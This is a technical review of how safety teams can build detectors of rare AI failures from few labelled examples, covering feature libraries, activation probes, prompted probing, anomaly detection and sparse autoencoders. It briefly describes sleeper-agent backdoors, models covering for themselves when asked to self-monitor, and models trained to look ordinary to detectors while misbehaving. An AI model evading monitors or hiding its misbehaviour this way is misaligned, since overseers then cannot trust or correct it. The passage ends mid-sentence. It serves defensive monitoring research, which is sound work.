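A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as an electrocardiogram. Scientists in many fields have invented ways to summarise one as a single number, for example its variance, its main frequency or how well each value predicts the next. In *Highly comparative feature-based time-series classification*, Fulcher and Jones (2014) tested over 9,000 of these summaries on 20 public datasets, using a collection that later became the software library hctsa. Between 6,220 and 7,684 of the summaries gave usable values, depending on the dataset.

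For each dataset, a program tried every measurement alone and kept the one that best separated the training classes with a linear discriminant. It then added the measurement that helped most in combination with those already kept, and repeated this step until training accuracy improved by less than 3% or reached 100%. It kept an average of 3.2 measurements per dataset.

Fulcher and Jones compared this with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new series the label of the most similar training series. One version, dynamic time warping, stretches the series in time to align them before comparing them. The designed features had the lowest error on 8 of the 20 datasets. On spectra of coffee samples, with only 28 training examples, a single feature classified the whole test set correctly, while the best nearest-neighbour method got 17.9% wrong. On an artificial dataset called CBF, the features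 got 28.9% wrong and time warping got 0.3% wrong. Fulcher and Jones note that their method does badly when the training examples are few and varied, because it is then hard to find a feature that has similar values across a varied class.

None of the competing methods learned features from data, so the experiment compares designed features only with the raw signal. It also used a single training set size for each dataset, so it doesn't show how much training data one approach needs to overtake the other.

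### The cost of choosing from a large library

A search through thousands of features can overfit even when the classifier is simple. Fulcher and Jones did not regard overfitting as a problem, because a linear discriminant is so simple. But on one of their datasets, 25 different features classified the training examples perfectly, and the program picked one of them at random. That feature did well on the test set, but a team with only eight failures should expect a feature chosen this way to do worse.

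Suppose the team builds a library of 7,000 measurements for transcripts and keeps the five that best separate its eight failures from its 10,000 ordinary transcripts. Suppose also that the measurements are all unrelated to the failure, independent, and normally distributed with variance 1. The chance differences between the class averages again have a standard deviation of about 0.35. The largest of the 7,000 differences will be about 1.4 in absolute value, and the fifth largest about 1.2.

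The team now flips signs where necessary and adds up its five winners, which differ by about 1.27 on average. After rescaling the sum to variance 1, the failures lie $\sqrt{5}\times 1.27$, or about 2.8, standard deviations above the ordinary transcripts. They vary around their own average with a variance of about 7/8, so the AUROC on the team's own data is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{1 + 7/8}}\right) \approx 0.98$$

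At a 1% false positive rate, this detector catches five or six of the eight failures but 1% of new ones, on which its AUROC is 0.5.

Cross-validation will miss this if the team picks the five measurements first and cross-validates only the classifier, because each held-out failure has already influenced the choice of measurements. The team has to repeat the selection inside every fold. A person who reads the eight failures and then invents a measurement to fit them has also made a selection, but nobody can count the possible measurements it was chosen from.

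A large library can also keep useful measurements out of the top ranks. A measurement with a true difference of 1 standard deviation would give an AUROC of 0.76 by itself. With eight failures, it would rank in the top five about 94% of the time in a list of 22 measurements, but only about 28% of the time against 7,000 useless ones. The team would need around 25 failures to do as well with the large library.

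Many hctsa measurements are near-duplicates, and Fulcher and Jones cite an estimate of about 1,000 distinct ones. Even with only 1,000 independent measurements, the five that did best by chance would still have an AUROC of about 0.96 on the team's own data.

### Cutting the library to 22

The developers of catch22, a set of 22 features drawn from hctsa, avoided most of this burden by using labels from many other tasks to choose the features. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classifiers, describes how they first removed features that were sensitive to a series's mean and variance and those that often failed to compute, leaving 4,791. They scored each feature alone on 93 classification tasks and kept the 710 with the best overall scores. Many of these were redundant, so they grouped features whose accuracy rose and fell together across the tasks and took one from each of the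 22 groups. For six groups, they chose a simpler feature over the top scorer.

With a decision tree as the classifier, the 22 features averaged 71.7% accuracy over the 93 tasks, compared with 77.2% for all 4,791. The 71.7% may be slightly too high, because the same tasks were used to choose the features and to score them. An existing package of 16 hand-picked features reached 69.4%, so the selection procedure improved on human judgement by only about two points.

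The full library was usually more accurate, scoring 50.2% against 31.8% on one difficult task. But on a dataset of just 28 electrocardiogram recordings, the 22 features reached 81.2% and the full library 60%. Theory would predict this with so few labels, but the full library's accuracy had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across folds, so the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers still use the catch22 feature set on signals that have no established features. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) applies it to frame timing in virtual and augmented reality and compares it with simpler summaries such as the mean and standard deviation.

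A safety team could borrow the procedure by using a plentiful kind of failure, such as lies that researchers told a model to tell, to cut a long list of measurements to about 20. It would settle on that list before looking at its eight examples of the rare failure. This would work only if the same measurements are useful for both kinds of failure.

### Five features and twenty drawings

The study closest to the team's case in number of positive examples comes from art history. In *Handcrafted Feature—Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings*, Ugail, Ritch-Frel and Matuzava (2026) trained a separate detector for each of ten artists, using only 20 authenticated drawings by that artist. This is *one-class learning*, which suits authentication because nobody can collect examples of every possible forgery.

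They described each drawing with five numbers: Fourier energy, the entropy of its grey levels, contrast, the smoothness of its texture, and a fractal dimension that measures the complexity of its lines. For each artist, a small neural network learned to compress the five numbers into two and then reconstruct them. A drawing unlike the training examples should be harder to reconstruct, so the detector rejected any drawing with an error above the 95th percentile of the training errors.

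The detectors accepted 75 of 90 genuine test drawings (83.3%) and 77 of 810 drawings by the other artists (9.5%). A plain Gaussian model of the same five features did somewhat worse, at 76.0% and 13.5%. Results varied a lot between artists. The detector for Thomas Sully made no mistakes, while the one for Guercino accepted 19 of 81 drawings by others, including seven of the nine by Michelangelo. With nine genuine test drawings per artist, even a perfect score is compatible with a true acceptance rate of 70%.

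One of the five features, Fourier energy, does not measure what its designers intended. Ugail and colleagues included it to distinguish fine marks from broad ones, but they add up the energy over all frequencies, and by Parseval's theorem that total depends only on the pixel values, not their positions. The entropy and contrast features ignore position too, so scrambling a drawing's pixels would leave three of its five features unchanged. Those three respond to the tone of the paper and the way a museum photographed the drawing, and Ugail and colleagues do mention digitisation as a possible influence on their results. A designed feature is easier to explain than an activation, but people still have to check that it measures what they think it does.

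Ugail and colleagues did not try learned features on the same drawings, so their results don't show which kind is better. An error rate of 9.5% would also be far too high for monitoring, because it would produce 950 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary transcripts. A team with that many ordinary transcripts would do better to use them as negative examples, or to train a one-class detector that flags departures from ordinary behaviour.

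### Wavelet features for private image classification

The *scattering transform* was among the best-known hand-designed features for images in the 2010s. It needs no training and passes an image through a fixed sequence of wavelet filters, which respond to patterns at particular scales and angles. Its designers chose the filters so that the output changes little when the image shifts or rotates slightly.

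Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, used it to study learning under *differential privacy*, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models, the training algorithm $A$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

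A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The training algorithm achieves this by limiting each example's influence on each update and adding random noise. The noise limits what the model can learn from a given number of labels, so private training is roughly like training with fewer labels.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Tramèr and Boneh report these accuracies on it:

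| Features | What shaped the features | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained from pixels | CIFAR-10 labels | 3 | 59.2% |
| Scattering, linear classifier | Human design | 3 | 67.0% |
| Scattering, small convolutional network | Human design, then CIFAR-10 labels | 3 | 69.3% |
| Pretrained network, linear classifier | Labels for 100 other image classes | 2 | 80.0% |
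| Pretrained network, linear classifier | Unlabelled ImageNet photographs | 2 | 92.7% |

Scattering features beat the network trained from pixels and were easier to tune. With the worst training settings that Tramèr and Boneh tried, the linear scattering classifier reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly more than the network reached with its best settings. This matters to a team with eight labelled failures, because it can't spare many for tuning.

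Scattering loses its advantage when each label provides enough information. Without the privacy noise, networks trained from pixels beat scattering on all three datasets in the study. With the noise, Tramèr and Boneh varied the training set from 10,000 to 550,000 images and found that the network needed about ten times as much data to overtake scattering. This is the clearest crossover in this literature, but even the smallest training set is far larger than the number of confirmed AI failures usually available.

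The advantage is surprising given the theory, because scattering increases the number of features, turning the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552. On the simpler datasets, the linear scattering classifier also had more adjustable weights than the network it beat. Tramèr and Boneh traced the advantage to faster training, because the classifier reached good accuracy in fewer small steps, before the noise did much damage. A designed feature set can therefore be useful even when it is large, if a simple classifier can learn from it quickly.

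### Features learned from other data

The networks in the last two rows of the table learned their features before any training on CIFAR-10 labels, and one of them learned its features without any labels at all. Only the *readout*, the linear classifier on top, had to be trained on the private data. These features beat scattering by 13 and 26 points, under a stricter privacy limit.

Researchers in fields with few labels had worked for years on learning features from unlabelled data. In *Unsupervised Deep Feature Extraction for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Romero, Gatta and Camps-Valls (2015) worked with satellite and aerial images, in which few pixels have labels. They trained the first layer of a network on random patches of unlabelled images, then trained each later layer on the outputs of the one before. They used labels only at the end, to train a classifier on the finished features.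 They report that this clearly outperformed principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data into fewer dimensions.

In later work on private learning, *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) cites successful transfer of features from public and even synthetic data and concludes that better features are essential.

Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed to learn the features, but training the readout still takes some labels. Tramèr and Boneh trained their readouts on tens of thousands of labelled images, so their results don't show how well a readout would do with eight positive examples.

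### A model that has practised on small tables

TabPFN extends pretraining to the readout. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but it works on tables whose rows are cases and whose columns are features. As *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) explains, it trains in advance on large collections of synthetic tasks. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows alongside the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without training on that table. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), the synthetic tables come from structural causal models, sets of equations for how some variables affect others. Human knowledge still enters through the choice of synthetic tables the model trains on.

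For decades, gradient-boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, were the usual choice for tables. The original TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 features. Version 2, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled 10,000 rows and 500 features, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes it as the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the next release outperformed a wide range of methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 features from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets.

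*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) is Prior Labs' report on its own September 2026 release, which keeps TabPFN-3's limit of a million rows and raises the limit on features from 2,000 to 6,000. This version is the first that could take the team's 10,008 transcripts with all 4,096 activations. The report ranks the 3.5 family first on seven benchmarks.

These results don't yet show that TabPFN would work for the team. *Closing the Context Gap* notes that the accuracy of such models depends heavily on how many labelled examples they get. Benchmark rankings also combine results from many kinds of table, and classifying a small table with balanced classes is a different problem from finding eight positives among 10,000 rows.

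Some benchmark datasets test TabPFN-3.5 on cases from a group that is absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. For a safety team, the equivalent is a failure on a kind of task that none of the eight came from. Across all such datasets, tuned conventional neural networks did better than TabPFN-3.5. On those with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best of those networks, in an evaluation that gave the TabPFN models the group labels on some of the datasets.

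The same report contains a recent comparison of designed and learned features for text. STRABLE is a benchmark of 108 tables with columns of names, addresses and short notes. Most models can't use these columns until the text is converted to numbers. Prior Labs used TF-IDF for this because it had been the strongest encoding on that benchmark. TF-IDF is a decades-old method that counts the words in each entry and gives less weight to words that are common across the table. The company's models that read the text directly scored higher.

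### Applying this to language models

A language model's activations are more like the pretrained image features than the network trained from pixels, because developers have already trained the model on huge amounts of text without any labels for the failure. The early successes of designed features are therefore a weak argument against probes, though a better one against training a new network from scratch on eight failures.

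However, pretrained features may not have as large an advantage in detecting a language model's false reports. Ordinary photographs contain the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10 images, so a network trained on them probably represents those objects. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about lying, but a model may not represent its own false report in the same way as a lie in a novel.

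Designers of text features also know of fewer changes that leave an example's label the same. Shifting a picture of a cat by two pixels doesn't change what it shows, and the scattering transform makes use of this. Few changes to a transcript are as reliable, because a slight rewording can turn an honest admission into an evasion. Swapping the names of people and products should usually preserve the label, and designers can also apply what they know about deception by comparing an agent's claims with its tool log.

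The selection problem carries over because it depends on the number of candidates and failures, whatever the features measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues fixed their 48 questions in advance. A language model could now write 7,000 such questions in an afternoon, and a team that kept the best five would have the same problem as with the chance winners above. The problem also arises when a team picks a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or uses an L1 penalty to select them.

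Word counts are worth trying on transcripts too, mainly as a check on the data. If a TF-IDF classifier separates held-out failures from other transcripts as well as the activation probe does, the failures may share a topic or a stock phrase, and the probe may have learned to detect that.

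## Probe experiments that vary the number of labelled failures

Two teams trained probes on language model activations with different numbers of labels, and their results with few labels seem to conflict. Tyagi and Heimersheim conclude that a handful of positives may be enough for a useful probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that a probe built to a production design scored close to chance with 32 labels. The teams used different tasks, models and probes, which explains much of the gap.

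### One to 150 positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on two tasks. In the first, the probes used activations from Google's Gemma-2-9b to detect spam in the Enron-Spam email collection. In the second, they used activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect dishonest answers to the MASK benchmark. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was finished, and then answers it again under pressure ("My boss says it was 1905"). The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly the first time, so a wrong answer under pressure was probably a lie rather than a mistake.

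They compared two ways of training at each number of positives from 1 to 150. One used all the negatives (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers), and the other used only as many negatives as positives. They repeated this for 13 probes and ten random seeds, and tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Twelve of the probes combined one of three types (linear, SAE or cosine-similarity) with one of four ways of combining a text's tokens. A cosine-similarity probe checks whether a new text's activations point more towards the average positive or the average negative, so it is closely related to the mean-difference classifier. The thirteenth was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

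The table shows what the extra negatives added, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. The last two rows are for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages.

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
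| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The gains at 1 to 10 positives are close to the 0.05 that the mean-difference formula gave for eight failures. By 50 to 150 positives, AUROC had little room left to improve. On MASK, this is partly because the 340 negatives do not greatly outnumber 150 positives.

On text messages, the extra negatives mostly reduced recall, probably because they taught the probe what ordinary office email looks like, which helps little in recognising an ordinary text message. A safety team should therefore take its thousands of negatives from the traffic the probe will monitor.

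The benefit also depended on the type of probe. Attention probes had lower AUROC with the full set of negatives, but often had high recall when trained on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the negatives overwhelmed the attention probes. They mention class weights only for the linear and SAE probes, so the attention probes may have fitted the majority class.

They also did without a validation set, as a team with a handful of failures would have to, and fixed every probe's settings in advance, such as a standard L2 penalty for the linear probes. In an appendix they tuned the penalty, but on a separate pool of examples that they didn't include in the count of positives. The main results have a smaller problem of the same kind, because the five best of the 13 probes were identified by their test scores, and a team with eight failures couldn't have known which five those would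 be. The table is therefore good evidence that extra negatives help a good probe, but weaker evidence of the score a team would get.

The spam task was also easier than it looks, because the test set included only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted. Tyagi and Heimersheim filtered the emails this way to test whether a probe can find information that a model already has. On those emails, prompting Gemma would separate spam from ordinary mail perfectly.

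When they repeated the spam task on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models usually needed fewer positives. There were exceptions. For example, the 1.7-billion model did better than the 4-billion one on text messages.

### Failures written by a language model

A team that can't find more failures can ask a language model to write some. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails, along with any it had already written, and asked for five new ones at a time. They discarded any batch that contained a duplicate.

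Doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, averaged over the five best probes. Doubling the number of real emails helped these probes about as much. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 probes. Performance fell at 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from.

The likely cause is that probes learned the generator's style. If a team has 8 real failures and adds 8 generated ones, real failures still make up half of the positive average. At 20 times the original number, 152 of the 160 positives are generated, and any style they share dominates the average. Cosine-similarity probes depend entirely on these averages, and they deteriorated badly, but SAE probes kept improving even at 20 times.

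GPT-4o mini wrote only spam, so its style was a clue to the label. A team could remove that clue by having the same model also write ordinary examples, as Zhang and colleagues did for AgentDecept.

The gain may not carry over to failures that matter more. Language models have seen a lot of spam, yet some of the emails were very similar. Tyagi and Heimersheim expect more trouble with misbehaviour at the edge of a model's abilities. If only a misaligned model could write realistic examples of its own misbehaviour, developers would have no easy way to check them.

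### Thirty-two to a million labels

Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe will do before training it. They built six datasets out of *minimal pairs*, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair contains the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. The tasks were to recognise false statements, agreement with a user's false claim (sycophancy), breaches of a given policy clause, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads (prompt injection).

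They trained probes on 20 base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each probe had between 32 and a million labels, about half of them positive, and they scored it on 36,000 other examples. They measured its error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For CC++, the larger of their two probe designs, the error roughly follows

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

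where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ the number of labels. $E(N)$ is the floor, the error that remains however many labels the probe gets. It equals $AN^{-\alpha}$, so it falls as models grow. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family of models, $A$ is 0.147 and $\alpha$ is 0.216, which means that a model twice as large has a floor 14% lower.

The bracket is the distance from chance down to the floor, and the fraction is the share of that distance the probe has yet to close. The share is 1 with no labels, falls to a half when $D\sqrt{N}$ equals $B$, and approaches 0 as the number of labels grows. Wu and Wei fit the constant $B$ for each task and family, and here it is 3,427. Because $D$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, a model four times the size needs half as many labels to reach the same share.

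The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72.7 billion parameters, which gives an error floor of 0.058 and a $\sqrt{N}$ of 8.53. With 100 labels, the fraction is 3,427/(3,427 + 853), or 0.80, and the error is 0.058 + 0.442 × 0.80, or about 0.41, for an AUROC of only 0.59. With 1,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.29 and the error to 0.18, for an AUROC of 0.82.

These predictions are rough. Over the 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the formula's root-mean-square deviation from the measured error was 0.030, and its largest deviation was 0.115. The typical deviation was 0.015 to 0.021 in the four other model families and 0.025 to 0.045 across the six tasks. Even a small deviation in error can mean a large difference in the number of labels needed. The formula implies that reaching an AUROC of 0.80 takes about 850 labels on the 72B Qwen2.5 model and 1,400 on the 32B model, but the measured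 curves reach it at about 480 and 4,700.

The tasks themselves differ far more than that. This table gives the approximate number of labels that CC++ needed on two of the Qwen2.5 models:

| Task | AUROC 0.80, 7B | AUROC 0.80, 72B | AUROC 0.90, 7B | AUROC 0.90, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 32 or fewer | 920 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 34 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 280 | 3,000 | 780 |
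| Policy violations | 2,600 | 1,100 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreaks | 5,000 | 540 | not reached | 20,000 |
| False statements | 6,200 | 480 | not reached | 2,900 |

Wu and Wei suggest that teams fit the formula on small models and use it to plan probes for larger ones. At the largest label counts, its predictions for the next model size were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. Over whole learning curves, which include the small label counts that matter here, they were that close in 47% of cases.

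They also used it to choose between adding labels and using a larger model to reach a target at lower cost, and the choice was correct in 33 of 45 cases. They measured cost as model size multiplied by the number of labels, which leaves out the price of a label. A team with eight failures may be unable to buy more at any price, but it could still run its transcripts through a larger model and probe that model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they ran Gemini's transcripts through an openly available model.

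### A small probe and a large one

Wu and Wei's smaller probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer, with 3,584 weights for the 7B model. CC++, which Anthropic researchers designed for production use, uses the activations of every token at all 28 layers and has 100,352 weights. It smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest one.

On false statements, the last-token probe did better than CC++ with few labels at every Qwen2.5 size. Its largest lead was 0.28 AUROC, with 32 labels on the 72B model. CC++ took the lead at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, CC++ was ahead by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

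Learning theory predicts this kind of crossover because CC++ has many more weights to fit. On the 7B model, the last-token probe needed about 99 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while CC++ needed about 2,100.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 72B model CC++ has 655,360 weights, over six times as many as on the 7B model, but it needed only about 240 labels to get halfway. Larger models seem to separate true from false statements much better, and this increase in $\Delta$ more than offsets the effect of a larger $d$.

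A probe that reads every token also has to learn which tokens matter. Wu and Wei isolated this effect by reading a single layer over the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels on the 7B model, a probe that used only the last token had an error 0.057 lower than one that learned a weight for each position. From 1,000 labels onward the learned weights were better, and with 10,000 their error was lower by 0.040. A language model tends to gather the information it uses for its reply at the last token, so choosing that position by hand reduces the number of labels the probe needs, but this helps only when labels are scarce.

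Weak regularisation could also explain some of CC++'s trouble at 32 labels. CC++ had at most a slight L2 penalty, whereas Wu and Wei chose the last-token probe's penalty from a very wide range.

### Why the two studies disagree

The near-chance scores at 32 labels came from CC++ on some of the harder tasks. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes had fewer weights to fit because they used a single layer, and they usually had hundreds or thousands of negatives.

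Their honesty task also used a model already trained as an assistant, which makes a large difference. Wu and Wei repeated the false-statement task with last-token probes on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. Their fitted curves suggest that 32 labels take a probe about 80% of the way from chance to its floor on the 72B assistant, but only about half on the corresponding base model. The models that developers monitor in deployment are assistants, so the base-model results probably understate how well probes with few labels would work on them.

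A few labels can look sufficient when the test data is easy. Wu and Wei tried 26 public safety datasets, and on 14 of them they could also score a classifier that used only word counts, which had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of those 14, CC++ reached at least 0.90 with 32 labels, but with the same number of labels it was near chance on false statements. Enron-Spam, which was not among the 26, comes from a 2006 paper about naive Bayes spam filters, which classify an email by its words. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared their probes only with one another, so it's unclear how much better the probes were than word counts.

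Real failures can resemble either spam or minimal pairs. A request for help with a weapon usually contains words that identify it, as spam does. An agent's claim to have sent a return label reads the same whether it is true or false, so a probe has to find the difference in what the model represents about its earlier actions. The minimal pairs are therefore the better guide for deception.

Every text in the six datasets comes from a script, a public collection or another model. The probes detect false claims and harmful requests in text that the monitored model reads. The experiments don't test the important case of detecting misbehaviour by the monitored model itself.

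### Asking a question before reading the activations

If the last token works well for probing because the model gathers information there, a developer can influence what it gathers by adding a question after the transcript, such as whether the passage contains violence. This method, called *prompted probing*, trains the probe on the activations at the end of the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues' question about truthful answers is an example.

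*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing generally made the best use of few labels. Its advantage over the same probe without the question was largest when labels were scarcest, and with plenty of labels it was about level with SAE probes. It also still worked fairly well when trained on English passages and tested on passages in other languages.

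A team can build a detector without any labels by asking the model a yes-or-no question and reading its answer. Tillman and Mossing compared the model's preference for "Yes" with its preference for "No" and found this a strong baseline. Probes outperformed it given enough labels, and they were much better at detecting wrong factual answers. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not help, and it tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence. A team with eight labelled failures should probably ask the question first and use the failures to check the answers before using them to train a probe.

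Prompted probing takes extra computation because the model has to process the transcript again with the question attached. It also relies on the model's cooperation. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model asked to monitor its own output might learn to cover for itself, and that the question could cue it to do so. An ordinary probe avoids giving this cue because it doesn't ask the model a question.

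Tillman and Mossing did not establish which part of the question produces the effect. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared different suffixes on three open models, using 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmless chat. They always tested a probe on a dataset that was not used to train it.

Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, which was already close to its ceiling. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. An instruction to read the message carefully changed average AUROC by less than a point, and on one dataset cut Llama's from 83% to 63%. So most of the gain in ranking came from making the model classify something, although naming the real classes did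 improve recall at a 1% false positive rate.

David and Fomin used up to 2,000 prompts from each dataset, so their results don't show whether a suffix reduces the number of labels a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing's learning curves are better evidence on that question, but they come from one model and balanced training data.

### Choosing which transcripts to label

A probe that is far too weak to use as a monitor can still help a team find new failures. Suppose that ten of the team's 10,000 ordinary transcripts are unnoticed failures. A reviewer who reads 100 transcripts at random will find 0.1 failures on average. The designed-feature probe in the theoretical example caught 10% of failures at a 1% false positive rate, so a reviewer who reads the 100 or so transcripts it flags will find one on average, ten times as many.

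This is a form of *active learning*, in which a classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. Many versions pick the cases the classifier is least certain about. When failures are very rare, the highest-scoring cases are usually a better choice, because nearly all the uncertain cases will be ordinary.

No published work seems to compare such strategies for activation probes, though related work exists. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) uses two different prompts to select the first examples for people to label. A model then gives the remaining examples provisional labels, and the system treats a label as less reliable if it conflicts with the nearest group of known examples. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (2026) is about choosing examples to put in a prompt.

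There is better evidence that the source of labels matters. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues started with a trained probe that had a mean AUROC of 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data it would monitor raised this to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

The forum post *Testing Few-Shot Coup Probes* describes a small experiment on models given a hidden bad behaviour. A few malicious examples from the monitored model itself improved a probe, which suggests that the first confirmed failure in real use is very useful for improving probes. But the size of the improvement varied widely with the layer and the method of averaging over tokens.

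A probe trained on eight outright lies will mostly find more outright lies. Unless the team spends part of its reviewing time on transcripts chosen without the probe, such as a random sample, it may never see a different kind of failure.

### Learning only from ordinary behaviour

A team with no confirmed failures can still describe the behaviour it is looking for. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when answering "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered a planted bad behaviour from other prompts. Tillman and Mossing tested a related method that takes the main direction along which prompted activations differ and uses labels only to decide which end is positive. It did no better than asking the model directly.

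An *anomaly detector* doesn't need a description of the failure either. Like the one-class detectors for artists' drawings, it learns from a single class, here the ordinary transcripts. The standard version uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, whose square is

$$m(x) = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector of the ordinary transcripts and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. This measures how far a transcript lies from the average, and a given departure counts for more in directions where ordinary transcripts vary little.

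The distance adds up departures in every direction, which makes failures hard to distinguish from ordinary transcripts. For 4,096 independent activations with variance 1, $m$ averages 4,096 for ordinary transcripts and has a standard deviation of about 90. Failures with a separation of $\Delta = 4$ raise $m$ by only 16 on average, so the anomaly detector's AUROC is about 0.55. The mean-difference classifier would reach 0.57 with one confirmed failure to estimate the direction from, and 0.69 with eight. If the activations had an effective dimension of 100, the anomaly detector would reach 0.77, but the mean-difference classifier would reach 0.85 with one failure.

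Researchers have mostly tested anomaly detectors on models with planted behaviours. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) looks for unusual behaviour without assuming that a rare codeword triggers it. In preliminary tests, the relative Mahalanobis distance, a popular refinement, did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* reports related experiments on models whose behaviour depends on a name in the prompt. In some of them, the detector could also use the test cases, without labels showing which were anomalous. A team could likewise give a detector an archive of trusted transcripts and a batch of new, unlabelled ones. Detecting anomalies became harder when the researchers added more names, perhaps because ordinary behaviour was then more varied.

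*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives its detectors 313 trusted examples and 4,096 others. The planted behaviour is a hostile reply when the prompt contains a particular marker or, in a harder version, when a biography describes a software engineer. In a third version, training also penalises the model if its activations differ between triggered and ordinary prompts. This tests a serious weakness, because the model could learn to look ordinary to the detector while it misbehaves.

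A team can also compare a suspect model with another model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public model assumed to be clean and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include an attacker's trigger, so the method can learn how the suspect model behaves without it. The method then examines a larger collection of prompts, which probably contains some close to the trigger. It suits a planted backdoor better than a failure that developed during ordinary training, because the public model might share that failure.

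Even a good anomaly detector will flag many harmless transcripts, such as those in a rare language or on an odd topic, so it is probably more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read than for raising alarms. If a reviewer finds one real failure among the hundred strangest transcripts, the team can start training a probe.

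## Feature dictionaries and hand-designed features as inputs to failure detectors

Most of the probes described so far take raw activations as input. A team with eight failures could instead give its detector features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a few hand-designed measurements. In the largest comparison to date, dictionary features did no better on average than raw activations. Hand-designed measurements have been tested less, but in one experiment a single well-chosen one did almost as well as a probe.

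### Why a dictionary might need fewer labels

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector of entries $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those entries:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that $\hat{x}$ is still close to $x$.

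If one entry were active when an assistant lies and inactive otherwise, the team would need only enough labels to find that entry, rather than enough to estimate thousands of weights. A library of 7,000 measurements contains some that match eight failures by chance, but such matches are much rarer in a dictionary whose entries are seldom active, even one with 131,000 entries. If each entry is active in one text in 1,000, and irrelevant entries are active at random, the chance that two failures both activate a given irrelevant entry is one in a million. The dictionary should then contain, on average, only about 0.13 irrelevant entries that match both, so two or three failures might be enough to identify the right one.

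This argument assumes that the dictionary has an entry for lying and that the failures share no irrelevant trait, such as all coming from shopping tasks.

The usual way to pick entries is to compare their average values in the two classes:

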